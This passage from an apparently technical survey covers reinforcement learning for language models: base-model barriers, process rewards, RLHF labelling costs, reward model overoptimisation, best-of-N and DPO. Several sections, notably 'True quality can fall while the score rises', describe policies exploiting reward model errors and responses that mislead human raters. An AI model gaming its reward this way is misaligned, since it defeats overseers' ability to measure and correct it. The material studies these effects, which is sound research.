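The overall error rate therefore depends on the prompts where the base model does worst. Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu describe these prompts with the likelihood quantile $Q(\varepsilon)$, defined so that the base model's success probability is at most $Q(\varepsilon)$ on a fraction $\varepsilon$ of prompts. Reaching an error rate of $\varepsilon$ takes about $1/Q(\varepsilon)$ attempts per hard prompt. If the base model has almost no chance of success on 5% of prompts and succeeds at least 1% of the time on the rest, training can bring the error close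 to 5% with a modest number of attempts. Going well below 5% may require exponentially many.

More pretraining can move the barrier, but this requires labelled examples. In the worst case, with fewer than about $1/(\gamma^2\varepsilon)$ examples, every pretraining method leaves the base model no better than random on a fraction $\varepsilon$ of prompts. With somewhat more examples, ordinary supervised training with an adaptive step size already achieves an error of about $\varepsilon$, which leaves little for reinforcement learning to improve.

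These lower bounds describe the hardest problems that satisfy the assumptions, so they do not show that every prompt with a low success rate takes exponentially long to learn. In a real network, success on related prompts may raise the chance of success on a hard one, which is the effect a curriculum aims for. The theorem's fixed features and worst-case problems allow much less of this transfer.

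Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu also compared Qwen3-8B with its base model on MATH-500, using 64 responses per problem. The fully trained model did better on most of the range, but each model had some problems with no correct responses. This is consistent with a barrier but is weak evidence for one. A model with a 1% success rate on a problem has a 53% chance of producing no correct response in 64 attempts, and the comparison does not separate the effects of reinforcement learning from those of other training stages.

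### Rewards for individual steps

A process reward scores a response before it is complete, for example after each token or each line of a proof. This can greatly reduce the search. A lock with three dials of ten digits each has 1,000 combinations, but if each dial clicks when set correctly, 30 attempts are enough.

Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu proved a corresponding result for language models. If a checker shows after each token whether the response is still correct, the worst-case number of queries falls from a multiple of $k^N$ to a multiple of $Nk$, where $N$ is the number of tokens and $k$ is the vocabulary size. For 128 tokens and a vocabulary of 32, that is a drop from about $5\times10^{192}$ to 4,096, before including the factor $1/\gamma^2$ and an additional term for the final accuracy.

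Checking after each token also requires much less of the base model, which only has to give the next correct token a reasonable probability when all the tokens before it are correct. If the model gives each of 128 correct tokens a probability of 50%, it writes the complete response about once in $3\times10^{38}$ attempts without the checks. With them, it needs about two attempts per token, or 256 in all.

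In their simulation, they pretrained a small model on 32 groups of prompts, then trained it for 4,000 updates with 1,024 responses each. In four of the groups, the pretrained model's chance of writing the correct response was below $10^{-12}$. The model made no progress on those four groups when it was rewarded only for complete responses, which is unsurprising, because four million attempts at those odds would produce about 0.000004 successes on average. When it was rewarded after each token, its average probability of a correct response on those groups rose.

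The proof assumes a perfect checker and a single correct response. Real problems usually have many solutions, and a step that looks odd may lead to a correct one. A learned process reward can also be wrong, and its errors affect every step it scores. Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu list learning such a reward efficiently as an open problem. Process rewards therefore remove the exponential search only where something can judge partial work reliably, such as a proof checker that verifies each line or tests that cover each part of a program.

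### Worst cases and large systems

Large-scale reinforcement learning has produced big gains despite coverage collapse and the base-model barrier. DAPO's 32-billion-parameter model made a large gain on AIME 2024, but when Yue and colleagues compared it with its base model, the base model still overtook it when both had enough attempts. Training can therefore greatly improve first-attempt success while reducing coverage.

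By late 2026, commercial models could contribute to research in this field. Huang and colleagues developed their core results themselves, but used GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 to apply their general theorems to particular algorithms much faster. Such abilities make it implausible that the exponential worst cases describe most useful tasks.

Improvements in commercial models are limited evidence of how far reinforcement learning can go beyond a base model. Developers have also improved pretraining, supervised fine-tuning and distillation, and each of these can make correct responses common enough for reinforcement learning to find. Separating the contributions would require comparing the same model's scores over many attempts per problem before and after each training stage, which outside researchers can't do for a commercial system without access to its earlier versions.

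## Consequences for training from human feedback

When a model of human judgement supplies the reward, extra training samples require only computation, because the reward model scores them automatically. But its scores are reliable only for responses similar to those that people have compared. A more efficient optimiser saves computation, but it also starts exploiting the reward model's errors sooner.

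### Labels and samples

To train InstructGPT, OpenAI used 33,000 labelled prompts for the reward model and 31,000 unlabelled ones for PPO. At DAPO's batch size of 8,192 responses, PPO would generate about as many responses in four updates as there were labelled prompts, and about eight million in a thousand updates, without needing more labels.

Du, Winnicki and colleagues (2024), in *Exploration-Driven Policy Optimization in RLHF*, analysed how the ratio of comparisons to samples depends on the length of training. In each round, their algorithm collects comparisons, fits a reward model to them, and then updates the policy $T$ times while the reward model stays fixed. Each policy update requires about as many samples as fitting the reward model requires comparisons, so comparisons make up a share of the samples proportional to $1/T$.

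A test of the algorithm used a small simulated task with 22 situations and five actions, and ran for 50 rounds of 2,500 comparisons. Increasing the policy updates per round from 50 to 200 raised the number of samples from about 13 million to 50 million, while the number of comparisons stayed at 125,000. The comparisons amounted to 0.962% of the samples with 50 updates per round, 0.490% with 100, and 0.248% with 200.

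The ratio is very different without a reward model. Zhang and Ying (2024), in *Zeroth-Order Policy Gradient for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback without Reward Inference*, estimate the gradient directly from human answers. Their algorithm makes a small random change to the policy's parameters, runs the policy with and without the change, and asks people which trajectory is better. The answers indicate how much the change helped, much as returns do in random search. The error bound is of order

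$$\frac{Hd}{T}+\frac{d^2\sqrt{\log M}}{\sqrt M}+\frac{Hd\sqrt d}{\sqrt N},$$

where $H$ is the trajectory length, $d$ the number of parameters, $T$ the number of gradient steps, $N$ the number of random changes per step, and $M$ the number of human answers per pair of trajectories. Halving every term takes twice as many steps, four times as many changes and about four times as many answers per pair, or 32 times as many human answers in total. For this method, slow convergence directly increases the amount of human work. With billions of parameters the bound is also far too large to be useful, and it guarantees only a stationary point.

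### When fresh labels are needed

Suppose a reward model is trained only on comparisons between replies of 50 to 200 words, and people usually preferred the longer one. The model may then give its highest score to a rambling 1,000-word reply, although nobody has judged a reply that long. Policy optimisation will push the policy towards such replies because it maximises the score.

As the policy changes, developers usually collect new comparisons on its current responses. Casper and colleagues point out that collecting new labels too early wastes information in the old ones, while waiting too long lets the policy move to responses that the reward model scores unreliably. The KL divergence from the starting policy and growing disagreement among several reward models can both serve as warnings, but asking people to judge the current responses is more direct. With 400 comparisons, the standard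 error of a win rate near 50% is 2.5 percentage points, so a check of this size would detect a large drop in quality but could miss a small one.

If a reward model undervalues some kind of response, the policy stops producing it, so the next set of comparisons will not contain it and the new labels cannot correct the error. Casper and colleagues warn that such errors can accumulate once the policy's responses lose their variety.

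Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, tested four rounds of relabelling, which required 4,000 labels in total. In each round, the latest policy answered 1,000 instructions twice, and a 7-billion-parameter reward model chose between the answers in place of a person. The researchers trained a much smaller reward model on these choices and then optimised a 410-million-parameter policy against it for 6,000 PPO steps.

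Relabelling reduced how much policies exploited the reward model's errors but did not end it, and most methods gained little after the third round. Training each new reward model on the labels from all the rounds so far worked best. Restarting the policy from the supervised model in every round was also safer than continuing from the latest policy, which often failed to recover from early damage. Restarting discards the computation spent on earlier policies but keeps the labels, so it is worthwhile if labels are scarcer than computation.

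### Policy optimisation as a tractable problem

Casper and colleagues divided the problems of training from human feedback into tractable ones and fundamental ones, which could be overcome only by a method that no longer counts as reinforcement learning from human feedback. They acknowledged that some cases were marginal. They classed policy optimisation as difficult but tractable because, they argued, better reinforcement learning methods could solve it. They listed difficulties including exploration, sensitivity to the starting point and biased value functions.

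Later results mostly support this classification. Plain REINFORCE outperformed PPO in Ahmadian and colleagues' experiments, and computing logits more precisely raised the maximum performance that Khatri and colleagues projected. Huang and colleagues' remedy for exponentially slow training, resetting the reference model, is still a form of training from human feedback.

The base-model barrier is harder to overcome, because a better optimiser alone would not be enough. People can still help by writing demonstrations or judging individual steps, so the problem remains tractable in Casper and colleagues' sense.

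They classed the exploitation of an imperfect reward model as fundamental. Progress on optimisation can therefore make this other problem worse.

### True quality can fall while the score rises

Human labels are too expensive for measuring true quality throughout many training runs, so Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, replaced the people with a "gold" reward model of 6 billion parameters. They trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on comparisons labelled by the gold model, and then optimised a policy against each small model. The policy's score from the gold model first rose and then fell, even as its score from the small model kept rising.

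They used both PPO and best-of-N sampling. The distance from the starting policy has an exact formula for best-of-N if no two responses have the same score. Let $u$ be the share of the starting policy's responses that score lower than the chosen one. For a single random response, $u$ is uniform between 0 and 1. For the best of $N$, its density is $Nu^{N-1}$, and the KL divergence is

$$\int_0^1 Nu^{N-1}\log\big(Nu^{N-1}\big)\,du=\log N-\frac{N-1}{N}.$$

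This is 1.84 for $N=16$ and 4.55 for $N=256$. Once $N$ is large, each doubling adds about 0.69.

With $d$ as the square root of the KL divergence, Gao and colleagues fitted the gold score's gain by

$$R_{\text{best-of-N}}=d\,(\alpha-\beta d),\qquad R_{\text{RL}}=d\,(\alpha-\beta\log d),$$

where the constants $\alpha$ and $\beta$ depend on the method and the reward model. They chose the best-of-N formula using data up to $N=1{,}000$, and it went on to predict the results up to $N=60{,}000$.

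For example, with $\alpha=1$ and $\beta=0.25$, the gold score under the best-of-N formula peaks at $d=2$ with a gain of 1, which corresponds to about 147 samples. With 16 samples the gain is already 0.90, so the other 131 add only 0.10. The gain returns to zero at $d=4$, or about 24 million samples. In general, the gain returns to zero at four times the KL divergence of its peak under the best-of-N formula, and at $e^2\approx7.4$ times under the reinforcement learning formula.

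These distances are not comparable across methods. PPO moved much further from the starting policy than best-of-N for the same improvement, because some changes to a policy increase the KL divergence without affecting the score. When Gao and colleagues compared the methods at equal scores from the small reward model, the results were more similar, and PPO reached a higher peak gold score. They also found that a KL penalty worked like stopping earlier and did not improve the gold score at a given distance, but cautioned that this could depend on the training settings.

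Random errors in the reward model cannot easily explain the fall in quality. Suppose the model's score is the true quality plus independent noise, and both are normally distributed with equal variance. A response that scores 2 points above average is then, on average, 1 point better than average in true quality. Selecting for high scores therefore gives half the improvement that the scores suggest, but it never lowers average quality. For quality to fall, the errors must behave differently, for example by becoming much larger on unfamiliar responses.

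### Newer tests of the formulas

Overoptimisation also occurs when a policy is optimised directly on comparisons, without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that Gao and colleagues' reinforcement learning formula also fits these methods when GPT-4 judges quality. The formula's typical error was half that of a quadratic curve in the KL divergence. Correcting for response length did not prevent the decline in quality and may have made it worse.

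Gao and colleagues had not found a clear rule for the effect of more labels, except that reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did little better than chance. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, propose one. If $M$ is the number of comparisons, $K$ the permitted KL divergence, $\sigma$ the standard deviation of true quality and $p$ the share of responses that are relevant to a given prompt, the possible gain is at most

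$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1+2pM)\}}.$$

The second term follows from counting the labeled responses. The comparisons involve at most $2M$ responses, and about $2pM$ of these are relevant to the prompt. The labels give no information about any other response, so the policy can at best pick the highest of $2pM$ random values. If quality is normally distributed, the expected maximum grows only as $\sqrt{\log(2pM)}$.

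If $p$ is 1%, 30,000 comparisons support a KL divergence of about 6.4, and 300,000 support 8.7. Moving further than this from the starting policy cannot raise the upper bound and risks exploiting errors. But $p$ is a simplification in the theory, and nobody knows its value for a real dataset.

Aouad and colleagues tested the rule using a 70-billion-parameter gold reward model and reward models they trained on 600 to 300,000 comparisons. For each trained reward model, they applied best-of-N with up to 8,192 responses and recorded the highest gold score. For the smallest reward models, a curve in $\sqrt{\log M}$ explained 99.2% of the variation, compared with 99.0% for a curve in $\log M$ and 57.1% for a straight line in $M$. These results are clear evidence of slow growth but only slight evidence for the square root. The evidence for the square root was stronger with the larger reward models.

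As the number of comparisons $M$ grows from 600 to 300,000, $\sqrt{\log M}$ rises by only 40%. If the rule holds for human labels, collecting more of them soon yields little extra quality. Aouad and colleagues tested the rule only with best-of-N and a reweighting of sampled responses that imitates the ideal result of training with a KL penalty. They have not tested it with human labels or by training a policy.

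### Judging a reward model through one training run

Since the true reward is unknown, developers often evaluate a reward model by training a policy on it and asking people to judge the results. Casper and colleagues note that this evaluation also depends on the reinforcement learning algorithm, the policy network and the amount of computation. Because the evaluation relies on human approval, the same signal used to train the reward model, a response that misleads people during training can mislead them again.

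Gao and colleagues' formula shows how weak optimisation can favour the wrong reward model. Suppose model A has $\alpha=1$ and $\beta=0.25$, and model B has $\alpha=0.8$ and $\beta=0.1$. The table gives each model's true gain from best-of-N.

| Samples per prompt | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.64 | 0.57 |
| 16 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| 1,000 | 0.95 | 1.35 |

A developer who tests with four samples would choose A, although B is much better under stronger optimisation. The faults that limit A have hardly any effect at four samples. A slow policy-gradient run can also hide them, because it may end before the policy reaches the responses that A scores wrongly.

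When a policy trained from human feedback performs poorly, the reward model may be wrong, or it may be accurate but score the policy's responses nearly equally, which makes learning slow. Testing each reward model at several distances from the starting policy, and with more than one optimiser, would help to distinguish these explanations. Because the result also depends on the optimiser, a safety test of a trained policy is weak evidence of how a policy trained on the same reward model with a better optimiser would behave.

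### Rare bad behaviour

Policy-gradient methods are particularly slow to remove behaviour that is already rare. The estimates below are inferred from the softmax formula, not measured in experiments. Suppose a model gives dangerous medical advice in one response in 100,000, and the reward model correctly scores this advice 1 point below the average response. Training uses 1,000 updates with 1,000 responses each, a step size of 1 and a separate logit for each kind of response.

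The advice appears about ten times in the million samples. Each appearance lowers its logit by 0.001, for a total of 0.01, so the advice becomes only about 1% rarer, going from about one response in 100,000 to about one in 101,000.

With a KL penalty of strength 0.1, the policy that maximises the objective would make the advice $e^{10}$, or about 22,000, times rarer relative to an average response. The problem here is the optimisation rather than the objective, because training ends long before it reaches that policy.

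A harsher score is of limited help. Reward models usually learn from comparisons, where a gap of 5 points means that people would prefer the ordinary response 99.3% of the time. With that gap, the same training makes the advice about 5% rarer. Making it 63% rarer would take a gap of 100 points, or odds of $e^{100}$ to one, and comparisons provide little training signal for learning such a large gap.

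The reward model may fail to detect the advice. If people compare two responses to each of 33,000 prompts, there is a 52% chance that none of the 66,000 responses contains it. Ordinary testing could easily miss it too, since 10,000 test responses would contain no example about 90% of the time. A service that generates 10 million responses a day would still give the advice about 100 times.

A real network uses the same weights for all its responses, so training against more common kinds of bad advice may also reduce the rare kind, or an unrelated update may make it more frequent. The calculation shows only that sampled examples have a weak direct effect on the rare kind.

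Developers can increase the training pressure against a harmful behaviour by searching for prompts that provoke it. If the model gives dangerous advice in 10% of its responses to certain prompts, 1,000 responses to those prompts contain about 100 examples of it. Casper and colleagues list deliberately difficult examples as one way to improve feedback data. They also warn that policies trained with a perfect reward can still fail when someone attacks them.

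### Best-of-N as an alternative to training

Best-of-N needs a reward model but no policy training, so it avoids plateaus, gradient noise and early commitment, and the original model keeps all its variety. It also affects rare bad behaviour very differently from policy-gradient training. Suppose the dangerous advice appears in 1 in 100,000 responses, equally often on every prompt. If the reward model always ranks it last, the best of two responses contains it only when both do, or once in 10 billion attempts. If the reward model mistakenly ranks it first, the best of 16 contains it about 16 times as often as a single response does. But if the model instead always gives dangerous advice on a few rare prompts, best-of-N has no better response to choose on those prompts.

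The main disadvantage of best-of-N is that each user prompt requires $N$ times as much sampling for as long as the system is in use. At $N=16$, the extra responses for about 333,000 prompts require as much sampling as a training run that generates 5 million responses, ignoring the compute for gradient updates and scoring. For a widely used system, training soon takes less compute overall. Best-of-N also finds only responses that the starting model already writes reasonably often.

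### Direct preference optimisation

Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023, trains the policy on the comparisons themselves. It starts from the best policy under a KL penalty of strength $\beta$, which multiplies each response's reference probability by $e^{r/\beta}$ and rescales the results. Solving for the reward gives

$$r(x,y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}+c(x),$$

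where $c(x)$ depends only on the prompt. A comparison involves two responses to the same prompt, so $c(x)$ cancels. If $y^+$ is the preferred response and $y^-$ the other, DPO raises

$$\log\sigma\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi(y^+\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^+\mid x)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi(y^-\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^-\mid x)}\right),$$

where $\sigma(z)=1/(1+e^{-z})$ turns the difference into a predicted probability that people prefer $y^+$. Training needs no reward model and no new samples.

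The gradient is also not scaled by how often the policy writes a response. If each response has its own logit, a pair at the start of training raises the preferred response's logit at a rate of $\beta/2$ and lowers the other's at the same rate, even if the policy writes one of them only once in 100,000 attempts. A labelled example of rare bad behaviour therefore has an immediate effect. The gradient from a pair shrinks as the policy learns to separate the two responses.

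Direct preference optimization (DPO) learns only from the responses in its dataset. If training shifts probability to a different kind of response, the dataset contains no comparison to correct the shift. A policy-gradient method would sample the new responses and score them, though the scores could be wrong.

### On-policy preference learning

On-policy preference learning applies the DPO objective to responses written by the current policy. The policy writes two or more responses to each prompt, and a reward model or another judge picks the best one. The policy is then updated on these preferences, and the new policy writes the next set of responses.

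DPO is closely related to policy gradients. At the first step, when the policy equals the reference model, the DPO gradient for a pair of sampled responses points in the same direction as GRPO's for a group of two. Neither gradient depends on how much better the preferred response is. The methods differ later because DPO shrinks the gradient for pairs that the policy already separates well.

*Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* (Kim, Yun and colleagues, 2026) compared on-policy and offline DPO on a Llama model with 8 billion parameters, using an existing reward model to label the responses. On AlpacaEval 2.0, a test of chat responses that corrects for their length, the original model had a win rate of 31.97%. Three passes of offline DPO over a fixed dataset raised this to 41.26%. Three rounds of on-policy DPO gave 39.83%, 43.16% and 45.44%, passing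 the offline result in the second round. However, offline DPO scored higher on TruthfulQA, which measures whether a model repeats common misconceptions, with 57.16% against 55.54% for on-policy DPO.

Kim and colleagues also tested REBEL, a related method that uses the latest policy as its reference in each round. Its AlpacaEval score peaked at 43.81% in the third round and fell to 42.90% by the fifth. They attribute this to the cumulative effect of repeated resets, since each round shifts more probability to the highest-scoring responses. The same accumulation helps when the reward is correct, as in Huang and colleagues' theory.

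*All Roads Lead to Likelihood*, an anonymous submission to the ICLR 2026 conference, compared online and offline training using the same human preference data. For the online version, a reward model trained on that data ranked 25 new responses to each prompt, and DPO used the best and worst. The table shows the percentage of the model's summaries that GPT-4o preferred to human-written ones.

| Training | 1.4 billion parameters | 2.8 billion parameters |
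|---|---|---|
| Supervised only | 26.2 | 30.5 |
| Offline DPO | 49.7 | 54.9 |
| Offline DPO, two passes | 52.2 | – |
| Online DPO from the supervised model | 56.1 | 60.8 |
| Offline DPO, then online DPO | 59.3 | 59.4 |

Extra gradient steps do not explain the difference. Online DPO starting from the supervised model took the same number of steps as one pass of offline DPO, and the combination in the last row took the same number as two passes of offline DPO.

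### Why online training often wins

In theory, the online version should have gained nothing, because the reward model learns only from the human comparisons, and sampling more responses adds no information about what people want. *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* proves that training a reward model and then optimising a policy on it leads to the same set of best policies as DPO if three conditions hold: both stages find exact optima, the reward models and the policies can represent the same set of rewards, and the policy class contains the unrestricted optima.

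An example with two responses, A and B, illustrates the proof. If people prefer A to B 80% of the time, the fitted reward for A is $\log 4$ higher than for B. With a reference policy that chooses each half the time and a KL penalty of strength 1, the best policy chooses A 80% of the time, which is odds of 4 to 1. DPO adjusts the policy until its predicted preference for A is 80%, which gives the same odds. At a strength of 0.5, both methods give odds of 16 to 1.

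The submission considers six explanations for the difference in practice. Its experiments provide evidence against five of them as complete explanations:

- on-policy samples have some value of their own;
- offline training stays less close to the reference model;
- online training is easier to optimise;
- reward models can learn from a wider range of data;
- reward models generalise better to unfamiliar responses.

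The remaining explanation is that judging a response is often simpler than writing one. Networks tend to need fewer examples to learn simple functions, so a limited number of comparisons may teach a network to recognise a good summary but not to write one. Optimising the policy on that simple reward model restricts the search to policies that are best for some simple reward, whereas offline DPO has to use the same number of comparisons to search among all policies.

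Two further tests support this explanation, though the paper acknowledges that the others are hard to rule out conclusively. In the first test, the summaries were two words long, which should make writing them about as easy as judging them, and online training raised the win rate only from 21.9% to 23.2%. In the second, the reward was a summary's word overlap with a hidden reference text. Judging a summary then requires knowing the reference, and anyone who knows it can copy it. Online training brought no improvement, scoring 0.352 against 0.354 for offline DPO.

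Kim and colleagues offer a different explanation, in which the data improve as the policy does. A poor policy rarely writes the responses that would distinguish a good policy from an excellent one. After one update it writes them more often, so the next comparisons are more informative. For a simplified policy with fixed features, they proved that offline learning needs at least about $C/\varepsilon^2$ comparisons to bring the parameters within $\varepsilon$ of their target, where $C$ measures how poorly the starting policy covers the useful responses. On-policy DPO needs about

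$$\max\left\{\frac{R^2}{\varepsilon^2},\ C\log\frac R\varepsilon\right\},$$

where $R$ limits the distance between the starting parameters and the target. With $C=10{,}000$, $R=10$ and $\varepsilon=0.1$, and ignoring constants and other logarithms, offline learning needs a million comparisons and on-policy learning about 46,000.

This saving requires correct labels for the new responses in every round. If people provide them, on-policy learning reduces the total number of labels, but people must keep labeling throughout training. If a fixed reward model provides them, people do no further labeling, but the policy converges to the reward model's preferences, including its mistakes. Kim and colleagues' theory therefore cannot by itself explain the gains in *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*, where the reward model was trained on the same comparisons as offline DPO.
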